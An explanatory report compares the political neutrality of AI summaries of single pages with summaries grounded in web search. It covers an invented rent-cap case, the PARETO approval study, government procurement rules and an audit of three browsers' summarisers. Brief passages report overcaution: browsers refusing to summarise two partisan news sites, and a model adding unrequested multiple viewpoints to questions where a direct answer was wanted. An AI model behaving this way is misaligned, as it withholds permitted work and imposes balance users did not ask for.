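# Neutrality of AI Summaries Built from Web Search Compared with Summaries of a Single Source

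## How a summary of one page differs from a summary of search results

An AI summary is a short account of a document or an issue, written by a language model. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage with plausible words. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on language models. Companies now build AI summaries into search engines, web browsers, chatbots and social networks, and many people read the summary before the pages it is based on, or instead of them. A summary of a disputed subject can favour one side.

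The model can get its material in three ways. It can write from model memory, which is what it retains from training. It can shorten one document that the user provides, which gives a single-source summary. Or it can search a collection such as the web and write from several documents it finds, usually with links to them, which gives a grounded summary. Engineers call the search step retrieval and the words sent to the search system a query. The whole method is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation.

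The choice of method matters for neutrality because it determines whose words the model works with. A single-source summary depends on one author. A summary grounded in search results depends on several, which is the main argument for retrieval, but a person or a system has to choose those sources. Slant is a lean towards one side of a dispute, and it can come from what a text includes, what it omits or how it words things. Framing is a narrower term for the choice of words and emphasis that suggests how a reader should see an issue, as when one writer calls a policy "tenant protection" and another calls it "price control". People also disagree about what makes a text neutral. Some want equal room for each side, which produces false balance if the evidence is unequal. Others want room in proportion to the evidence, or a text that opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible,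 a standard known as maximum equal approval.

### Where readers meet these summaries

Firefox's "Summarize Page" option is a simple example of a single-source summary. According to Mozilla's *Access AI chatbots in Firefox*, the browser sends the chatbot's provider the open page's content, its title and a prompt (the written instruction for the model). The reader chooses the page, and the browser adds no other documents.

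Grounded summaries reach far more people, mostly through Google. AI Overviews are short AI-written answers that Google places above its ordinary list of links, and AI Mode is a fuller, conversational version. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) classifies the overviews as retrieval-augmented generation rather than answers from memory, because a version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages that Google's search systems supply. In the remarks for Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), the chief executive announced that the company had combined the two products in one search experience.

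Chatbots can also search the web, but they do not always do so. The same chat may contain both answers from model memory and summaries based on search results. Citations are the easiest way to tell them apart. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tells users that every response built on web search includes citations.

Context notes, a newer case, are short sourced notes that a platform attaches to social media posts to correct or explain them. In 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began letting AI programs propose them alongside the human volunteers in its Community Notes programme. An AI note writer generally needs retrieval because a note must cite evidence outside the post.

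The latest figures on exposure, from the Pew Research Center, show that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Some 59% see them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Pew surveyed 5,166 adults in the last week of August 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points (Reed, 2026, *Methodology*). The answers depend on what people notice, and Eddy acknowledges that part of the rise may come from people spotting the summaries more readily. Seeing a summary is not the same as reading it. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, put the share of US adults who read AI Overviews at 60% in June. Google counts more than 2.5 billion AI Overviews users worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported in May.

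Far fewer US adults get news from chatbots than from search engines. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never do. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes. Most readers who see an AI summary of a disputed local vote will therefore probably see it on a search page they would have visited anyway.

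### An invented example: the Eastmere rent cap

Suppose the council of Eastmere, an invented city, voted seven to six last Tuesday to limit yearly rent increases to 3% in buildings more than fifteen years old. Five web pages are relevant to the decision.

| Publisher | Content of the page |
|---|---|
| City council | The text of the rule and the record of the vote, without arguments |
| *Eastmere Courier*, the local newspaper | A news report with quotations from two landlords and one tenant |
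| Landlords' association | A statement against the "rent freeze", warning that owners will put off repairs and builders will go elsewhere |
| Tenants' union | A post welcoming "protection from eviction by rent rise", with stories of families who can now stay |
| University housing researcher | A review of rent caps in other cities, from before the vote: sitting tenants stayed longer, and fewer homes came up for rent |

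A resident asks an AI system whether Eastmere's rent cap is a good idea.

When the model answers from memory, it cannot consult any of the five pages. Its training ended months before the vote, so it has no information about the 3% limit or the narrow majority. It was trained on a great deal of writing about rent control elsewhere, including textbooks, opinion columns, forum arguments and campaign material, in proportions that nobody outside the developer can inspect. It may produce a competent general account of the debate from this material, but it may also make up the missing details, which engineers call hallucination. The mix of training text or the developers' later adjustments to the model's behaviour could slant the answer, and the resident has no list of sources to check it against.

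With the summarise button, the result depends on which page the resident has open. The landlords' association page has the warning about repairs and builders and the phrase "rent freeze", but nothing from tenants. An accurate summary of that page will repeat its slant. Faithfulness measures only the degree to which the source supports each statement in a summary. The model can also add slant of its own through coverage, meaning how much of a source's content reaches the summary. If it cuts the *Courier* report to three sentences, it may leave out the only tenant in it. Model memory can still affect the summary when a page is open, as Mozilla cautions that a chatbot's output reflects its training data as well as the prompt.

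Retrieval could give the model all five pages. It can also start from one of them, since Google lets developers combine a web search with URLs they supply. A series of choices by different parties determines which pages the model receives and how much of each ends up in the summary.

### From the question to the cited summary

The user makes the first choice by wording the question. "Is Eastmere's rent cap a good idea?" leaves the verdict open, while "Why will the rent cap hurt Eastmere?" assumes one. Google acknowledged in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode may answer differently depending on whether a user asks why an iguana is a good pet or why it isn't, because its systems aim to return what the person seems to be looking for.

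Users seldom notice the choice of whether to search at all. In a chatbot, the model usually makes it. According to Google's instructions for developers who connect Gemini to its search engine, the model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process, though users can also request a search themselves. On Google's results page, the company's systems determine whether an AI overview appears, using criteria it does not publish. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google over 40 days in spring 2026 and found an overview on 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Politically sensitive topics drew markedly fewer overviews. Trending queries are not a sample of all searches, so the overall rate may not hold for everyday use. Given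 the gap between questions and other queries, though, a resident who types a full question about the rent cap is probably much more likely to get an AI summary than a neighbour who types "Eastmere rent cap".

When the model does search, it writes the queries itself and seldom just copies the user's words. Google's guide for website owners describes "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and sends them at the same time. A question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to one search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. ChatGPT can search in rounds, using early results to choose later queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about a type of cancer drug, and ChatGPT sends a broad query, reviews the results, and then searches for one named compound. ChatGPT may also use the user's approximate location and saved memories,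 which are facts stored from earlier conversations, so a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones.

To answer the resident's question, a model might search for "Eastmere rent cap vote", "rent control effects on housing supply" and "rent cap benefits for tenants". Without the query about benefits, the tenants' union page is less likely to turn up. A saved memory that the resident lets out two flats could plausibly steer the queries away from benefits for tenants. Developers of such tools also have a financial reason to limit the number of queries, because Google charges them $14 per 1,000 searches beyond a monthly free allowance.

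The search system then looks through an index, a catalogue of pages its software has already visited, and returns a ranked list. Website owners have some control over what it can find. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, a short extract, and the site's settings must allow its use in those features. OpenAI asks owners to admit its crawler, the program that visits pages. If the *Courier* blocks these systems and the landlords' association allows them, the only newspaper report is excluded before ranking. Neither company publishes its ranking formula. Google states that its AI features rely on the same core systems as ordinary search, and OpenAI mentions only "multiple factors" that should favour relevant and reliable information.

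The system keeps some pages from the ranked list and some passages from those pages. These make up the source mix, meaning which publishers the summary draws on, what kind they are and which sides they represent. Outsiders can see very little of this stage. In the Eastmere case, the system might keep the council's page, the landlords' statement and the *Courier* report, but use only the *Courier* paragraph that quotes the two landlords. The summary would then draw on three publishers without including a tenant's view. The source mix also depends on what is available on the web. Google warned in 2025 that if the vast majority of the available material takes one view of a topic, AI Mode's responses may reflect that imbalance.

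The model then writes the summary. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which calls such products answer engines, explains that the software gives the model a prompt containing the user's query and the retrieved sources, with instructions to compose a self-contained answer from them. The company controls those instructions, but the model determines the order of points, the verbs and the omissions. It may write that the rent cap will "protect tenants" or that it will "restrict owners". False balance can also arise at this stage. Google conceded that AI Mode may occasionally equate things that are not equivalent when a user asks it to compare them. The model may also draw on what it learned in training, since researchers have had limited success in holding models to the documents in their prompts, according to Venkit and colleagues. An Eastmere summary might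 therefore contain a general remark about rent control that none of the retrieved pages supports.

Last, the system attaches citations. In a Google example for developers, a model asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and returns two sentences, the first linked to Al Jazeera's website and the second to that of UEFA, European football's governing body. Markers in the data record which text goes with which link. A reader can therefore check a single claim quickly, and OpenAI advises users to do so because search results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. But checking the links does not show what the system left out. A resident who opens every link under the Eastmere summary can confirm the vote, the 3% limit and the landlords' warning without learning that the tenants' union had published anything.

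## Deciding what a neutral summary should achieve

The Eastmere summary that leaves out the tenants' union is accurate but incomplete. Whether that makes it a bad summary depends on the standard a reader holds it to. People who call a text "neutral" or "biased" usually have at least one of five standards in mind.

| Standard | Requirement for a summary about the rent cap |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The sources support every statement, and the summary keeps their meaning |
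| Even-tempered wording | The summary's own words favour nobody: "limit on rent increases", not "rent freeze" or "protection" |
| Coverage of every serious position | Landlords and tenants both appear, each with their main reasons |
| Room in proportion to evidence | A claim with good research behind it gets more space and firmer wording than a claim with none |
| Equal approval | Landlords and tenants approve of the summary equally, and as much as possible |

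Wikipedia's editors follow a version of the proportion standard called "due weight", which says that an article should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. Volunteers don't have to judge the evidence themselves, but the quality of the result depends on how well those sources have judged it.

### Where the standards conflict

Suppose a landlords' association calls a rent cap a "rent freeze" on its page, although the cap still allows increases. A summary that repeats the phrase as its own is faithful to the page but loaded. A summary that says "limit on rent increases" instead is more even, but it no longer tells the reader how the association is campaigning. The model can usually resolve this conflict by writing that the association calls the cap a "rent freeze".

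Evenhanded wording can also obscure the evidence. Suppose the tenants' union had claimed that rent caps never reduce the number of homes for rent, while the university review found fewer homes for rent in other cities with caps. Writing "Opinions differ on the effect on supply" would upset nobody but would mislead readers about the research. It would be more accurate to write that the review contradicts the union's claim, though many tenants would take that as siding with the landlords.

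When the evidence strongly favors one side, coverage conflicts with proportion, and the result is false balance. Stray (2025) uses the shape of the Earth as an example in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. A summary that gives equal space to the best arguments for a round and a flat Earth covers both positions, but a reader who knew nothing else might conclude that experts disagree. Stray thinks constant hedging about such a well-supported fact would be tiresome. But Stray would include the flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them, in the hope that the case for a round Earth proves more convincing, and perhaps also in a policy debate that depended on the question.

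Proportion to evidence also conflicts with equal approval. People who believe in a flat Earth will dislike a summary that gives their theory one dismissive sentence, and the writer could probably raise their approval only by giving the theory more room than the evidence justifies. Equal approval conflicts with faithfulness too. Many tenants will dislike any accurate summary of the landlords' association page. To win them over, a model would have to soften the page's claims or add arguments that the page does not contain.

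### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed maximum equal approval after rejecting two more familiar goals. The first, objectivity, is too weak because a writer can mislead people with only true facts by choosing which ones to include. The second, avoiding all influence on readers, is worse because, as Stray points out, a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts might persuade someone.

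Stray took the alternative from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the major participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they disagree with each other. To apply this idea to AI, researchers survey people on each side, asking whether a text fairly includes their view rather than whether they would have written the same text.

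*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines maximum equal approval formally. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval a response gets from the two sides, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A response lies on the Pareto frontier if no other available response would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval response is the one on that frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

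Suppose Eastmere's landlords and tenants rate three summaries of the rent cap dispute:

| Summary | Landlords (s₁) | Tenants (s₂) | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No: B scores higher with both sides |

C has no gap between the two sides, but switching from C to B makes both sides happier, so the rule eliminates C before comparing gaps. It keeps A because switching from A to B would leave the landlords 0.12 worse off. It then chooses B, which has a smaller gap than A. Without the frontier, the rule would choose C, and a bland text that pleased nobody could count as ideally neutral.

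The rule also differs from choosing the highest average. A fourth summary with scores of 0.95 and 0.45 would average 0.70, against 0.67 for B, but the rule would still choose B because the fourth summary's scores are 0.50 apart. Researchers could measure imbalance in other ways, such as by the ratio of the two scores or by the score of the less satisfied side. The choice of measure makes no difference in theory if the frontier is continuous and includes a point of exactly equal approval. But nobody can test every possible text, so the rule can only select the best of the summaries that people have rated.

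Stray and colleagues justify the rule with an idea from work on conflict mediation, that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have opponents share one source than each trust their own. They acknowledge that a text both sides approve of may not be true. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side and weak ones from their own, which would make the winning text more accurate, but they leave that for future studies to test.

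Someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks a survey can handle perhaps three to five groups. An adversary could exploit the popularity criterion by making a fringe view look widely held.

Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties alike preserves the existing order, and equal counting is open to the same objection. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and that equal counting gives a small group as much weight as a large one. That reply is weaker in Eastmere, where landlords are probably both fewer and richer than tenants.

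### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the rule in a survey and released the data as PARETO. They chose 20 US policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and a $15 minimum wage, and left out purely factual disputes. For each issue they prepared ten questions, nearly all lightly edited Reddit posts. Two were neutral, and eight leaned mildly or strongly for or against the policy. One of the mild ones was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

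Five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama Maverick and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) each answered all 200 questions in about 150 words. The researchers gave them no instructions about taking sides and call the results default answers. GPT 5.4 then wrote three more answers to each question: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced answer. The balanced answer condensed the two arguments into paragraphs of equal length, with a short opening and a closing remark on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers. There were 1,600 answers in total.

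The 7,434 participants, all from the US, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each gave a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each answer by responding to seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings in total. The researchers converted the five-point response scale to scores from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.68 is an average strength of agreement, not the percentage of people who approved. Each answer had only about 19 raters, so the average for a whole issue is much more reliable than the score of any single answer.

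The researchers defined the sides by people's positions on each issue, not by party. To combine the issues, they labelled one position on each issue as more conservative and the other as more liberal.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
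| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer did best overall. It reached the frontier on 17 of the 20 issues and was the maximum equal approval answer on 12. Its design did not guarantee this result, because one side might have distrusted AI more or thought the answer chose poor arguments for its position. But the comparison does not show that GPT is the most neutral of the five models, since only GPT was told to balance its answer.

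People gave about 0.75 to an answer that argued their own side and slightly under 0.70 to the balanced one, an average drop of less than 10% on both sides. Their agreement that the answer was fair hardly changed. Some topics showed larger drops. Ratings for the balanced answer fell 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funds to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". For these readers, the goal of equal approval conflicts with the goal of full coverage.

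Default answers from GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude pleased liberals more than conservatives. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.12, and narrowest for Claude, at 0.06. On school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech, though, most default answers did better with conservatives. Grok's averages were almost even, but its answers resembled summary C in the Eastmere example, because some other answer nearly always pleased both sides more. They reached the frontier on only one issue. Grok also leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation, which partly cancelled out in the average.

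Answers to charged questions got significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for default answers. A company that tests its model only on neutral survey questions will therefore probably overestimate how well the model does with real users.

Participants seldom complained of false balance. They strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, and about a tenth of the comments on those answers mentioned false balance, or roughly one rating in 250. This low rate is somewhat reassuring for questions of value, but it is little evidence about factual disputes, because the study excluded them.

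The study probably did not test grounded summaries either. Stray and colleagues publish their prompts and settings, even noting that they switched off the models' extended reasoning, but they mention no web search or retrieved documents. The default answers therefore almost certainly came from model memory. The balanced answer is closer to a grounded summary, because GPT wrote it from two opposing texts in its prompt. But those texts were equally long and fluent and came from the same model, and search results are rarely so evenly matched. PARETO supports the claim that a well-balanced text can satisfy both sides, but it does not show whether a system that has to find its own sources can produce one.

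### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no standard can deliver complete neutrality. A moderate position between left and right is still a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. No one could confirm that a system was neutral either, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. There are also technical obstacles. The people who choose the training data and rate the model's answers bring their biases with them. A model's output also varies between runs, so a model that was neutral on average could still write a slanted answer.

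Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Applied to Eastmere, they would look like this:

| Approximation | In the Eastmere case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to discuss the rent cap | The resident learns nothing |
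| Avoidance | It gives the date of the vote but no view on the cap's merits | The answer may frustrate or confuse |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable position | Long answers, disputes over what is "reasonable", false balance |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted summary and labels the slant | The slant can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | Landlords and tenants get the same answer | No adaptation to personal needs |
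| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that matches their own leaning | Existing views harden |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Residents choose among systems with different leanings | Contradictory answers and too much information |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposites, but both can plausibly be called neutral, so a developer who promises neutrality without saying which kind has promised very little. Maximum equal approval fits best with reasonable pluralism and adds a way to choose among the possible texts.

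Fisher and colleagues also tested which of these approaches four models took. For questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers thought a direct answer appropriate, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers. GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6% of cases. These models date from 2024, and the researchers describe their choice of desired answers as subjective, so the figures are better evidence that a cautious model can add unwanted balance than of how current systems behave.

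### The US government's requirement

US federal agencies have had to turn the word "neutral" into contract terms. Under President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), they may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of such a dogma.

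The neutrality principle forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the second condition by disclosing the model's standing instructions, its test results or similar documents. A model with a lean may therefore qualify for this exception through what Fisher and colleagues call transparency. A slanted summary of the landlords' association page also seems acceptable, since the user asked for a summary of that page.

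The order contains no method for measuring neutrality. The guidance that followed, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, mostly lists documents. Agencies, which had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints about biased output. They may also ask for bias test results and for features that make a model cite its sources. Vought, the White House budget director, adds in a footnote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The suitable standard thus depends on what the tool summarises, even though the rule applies to every language model an agency buys.

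In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, object that the order defines ideological bias so broadly that it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. They see the order as pressure to make models more conservative "under the guise of neutrality". They also point out that neutrality has no widely accepted definition and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed their own tests for political bias because no shared test exists.

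By autumn 2026 federal agencies were applying the order differently. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from its standard contract clause. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend them at any time. The clause explicitly covers AI-enabled document tools, so it should apply to many summarisers. The Pentagon stayed closer to the order's original wording. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of October 20 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates for enforcing both principles.

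### Which standard suits which summary

For a single-source summary, faithfulness should come first. A user who asks for a short version of the landlords' association page wants to know what the association claims, including claims that are one-sided or wrong. The model should use neutral wording, attribute loaded phrases to the association and name the publisher near the top, so that the reader can allow for the slant. The summary needs to cover only what is on the page, including any point the association concedes to tenants. The model should not aim for equal approval of the content from landlords and tenants, because tenants have good reason to dislike the page itself. Both groups might well agree that the summary is a fair account of the page, though, and a survey could test this.

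A summary built from web search has to meet more of the standards than a summary of a single source, because the system chooses the sources and is therefore partly responsible for any slant. Each statement must still be checked for faithfulness to its source. Beyond that, the best standard depends on the type of claim. On questions of fact, the summary should give each position space in proportion to the evidence, even if one side is unhappy with the result. On questions of value, it should cover the serious positions, and maximum equal approval is a reasonable way to choose between drafts.

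People can disagree about which claims are factual and which are about values. Stray and colleagues believe that most real controversies mix the two, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. A writer can still separate facts from values sentence by sentence. In Eastmere, the summary can report both findings of the university review, regardless of who dislikes them. Whether security for present tenants is worth fewer homes for newcomers is a question of value, so the summary should give each side's answer in terms its supporters would accept.

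## Summarising a single source

A single-source summary can only be as balanced as its document. Suppose an article about the Eastmere rent cap makes six points for the landlords and two for the tenants. A faithful four-point summary keeps those proportions, giving the landlords three points and the tenants one. Giving each side two points would misreport the article's balance, even though it would look fairer. It would also include both of the article's points for the tenants, so any further tenant argument would have to come from another page or the model's memory, and the result would no longer be a summary of that article.

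The model can still change the wording. If the article says that the council is "robbing" owners of their income, the summary can say that owners expect to lose income. This makes the tone calmer but leaves the count at three to one. How much this helps is uncertain. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found in *Can AI Debias the News?* that replacing emotive words with milder ones did not raise conservative readers' trust in liberal headlines, but reframing the issue did.

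Some researchers consider it a mistake for a summary to soften its source, for example by turning an angry editorial into calm prose, even if every fact is right. *P^3SUM* (2023) holds that a summary should preserve the author's political perspective. It rated articles and their summaries as left, centre or right, and found that the six older systems it tested altered the rating significantly. So did more than half of the reference summaries, which developers use as examples of good work, in two standard news collections. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) argues that a journalist's morally charged words carry judgements about people and events, and offers a method for keeping those words in summaries.

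### The audit of three browsers

The best evidence on how summarise buttons affect slant comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US news outlets, of which five lean left (such as MSNBC and CNN), five are centrist (such as Reuters) and five lean right (such as Fox News). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser and requested the built-in assistant's default summary. After discarding failed attempts, very short articles and pages with only video or audio, the researchers had 13,777 articles summarised by all three browsers, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

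The researchers had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped both because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, so the results may not hold for the most partisan sites.

A language model rated each article and each summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and rated 5,396 articles as slanted. Summaries were less slanted than the article for 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones, or about three in ten overall. The rest showed no reduction, which is consistent with the example of the eight-point article, because wording is only part of slant and a summariser has little control over the other parts.

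The browsers seldom added slant. Of the 8,381 neutral articles, 94.7% received neutral summaries and 5.3% received slanted ones. Xia and colleagues also give a figure of 2.6%, which appears to be the average of the leftward and rightward rates. Because neutral articles are more common, the totals are closer than the percentages. Roughly 4,950 summaries were less slanted than their article, and 1,330 had a slant that their article lacked.

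The three browsers differed a good deal.

| | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the article supports | 88.3% | 76.6% | 83.4% |
| Sentences the article contradicts | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Sentences nobody can verify from the article | 9.9% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Left-leaning articles with a less slanted summary | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning articles with a less slanted summary | 53% | 28% | 19% |
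| Angry articles with a less angry summary | 73% | 53% | 42% |
| Fearful articles with a less fearful summary | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| Articles without fear whose summary expressed some | 6% | 15% | 14% |

The rating model classified Comet's summaries as neutral only slightly more often than the original articles (62.7% against 60.8%). The share was 67.9% for Chrome's summaries and 74.8% for Edge's.

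On average across the browsers, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. In Edge it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. No browser showed a statistically significant difference between left, centre and right, so any change in slant did not come from getting one side's facts wrong more often.

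The browsers reduced anger much more often than fear. On average, they made the summary less angry than the article for 56.1% of angry articles, and added anger when summarising only 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear for 21.2% of fearful articles and added it for 11.7% of articles that had none. For articles on immigration, crime and the Middle East, they added fear about as often as they reduced it.

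Xia and colleagues read 70 articles whose summaries were all more fearful than the originals, and traced most of the change to compression. A long article builds up to a criticism with context, hedges and quotations from both sides, but the summary puts the criticism in its first line. In one case the change came from the order of events, because the article opened with firefighters bringing a fire under control and the summaries opened with the fire breaking out.

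Compression also gives the model more influence over emphasis. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied an extreme case in which 27 mostly older systems summarised BBC articles in one sentence each. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a particular interpretation, by wording, emphasis or omission. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often had a higher rate of framed summaries than the human writers. For one article, the human summary reported that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model wrote of "a growing scandal". Political news was the most framed topic even among the human summaries, at about 53%.

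That result is compatible with the browser audit because the two studies used different baselines. Pastorino and Moosavi compared summaries with human-written ones, while Xia and colleagues compared them with the source articles. A summary can be less slanted than its source and still more framed than one by a careful editor. Framing in Pastorino and Moosavi's sense also need not favour a party, as the donkey meat example shows.

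The publisher's name may also influence the summary. In the audit, 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and only 1% received left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The articles may have contained faint cues that the rating model missed. But *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) tested models on the same article under different outlet names, and changing the name altered how positively or negatively the summaries portrayed the people and organisations in it. In the most sensitive model, the share of negative portrayals changed by an average of 16 percentage points compared with a summary written without an outlet name. The shifts did not always match the outlet's politics, and summaries vary somewhat between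 runs anyway, so the outlet's name is only a possible explanation for the pattern in the audit.

### Right-leaning articles in Edge

Edge reduced slant in 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally.

To find out why, Xia and colleagues compared the three browsers' summaries of 15 articles. Where Comet reported that an article argues it is misleading to blame Trump for something, Edge wrote that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible, which turns the author's claim into an open question. The researchers also found that Edge's standard opening line, which normally includes the phrase "clear, concise summary", had "neutral" in place of "concise" in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles, against 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones. They conclude that Edge may have a bias towards toning down pro-Republican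 content. They cannot tell whether this comes from the underlying model, Microsoft's instructions to it or a safety policy, because outsiders cannot inspect the product.

A second imbalance appeared in all three browsers. The summaries toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats the two figures were almost the same, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

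The researchers attribute much of the difference to the articles themselves. They read 20 articles with their summaries and found that praise tends to rest on upbeat framing and selective quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism tends to be the substance of the article, so a summary that dropped it would have little left to report. Articles hostile to Republicans were usually devoted to that criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. The larger sample supports this, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

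The explanation is plausible, though it rests on only 20 articles. It also describes a general weakness of softening. A model that removes tone and keeps substance will treat two equally partisan articles differently if one relies on tone and the other on accusations. The Eastmere landlords' statement consists mostly of predictions about repairs and builders, which a summary would keep. The tenants' union post relies on the stories of families who can now stay, and a summariser could easily reduce those to "some tenants welcomed the cap". The landlords' case would then look stronger, even though neither summary contained a biased word.

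### How far to trust the labels

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated the 41,331 summaries for slant, attitudes to the parties, anger and fear, and the newer GPT-5.5 checked their accuracy. Xia and colleagues then tested both models' assessments against human judgement.

In the accuracy check, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human labels on 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries. The test of the slant ratings was smaller, covering 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator on 80% of them, about as often as two human annotators matched each other (79%). Agreement was 80% for anger and 74% for fear.

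Most disagreements about slant were between neighbouring points on the scale, but even these matter because a slanted article and its neutral summary are often only one point apart. If GPT-5.2 wrongly rates a neutral article as left-leaning and then rates its summary correctly, the audit records a reduction that never happened. The opposite error creates a false case of added slant. Both percentages are therefore probably somewhat too high. These errors affect the overall share of neutral texts less, and that share rose in all three browsers, though by only two percentage points in Comet.

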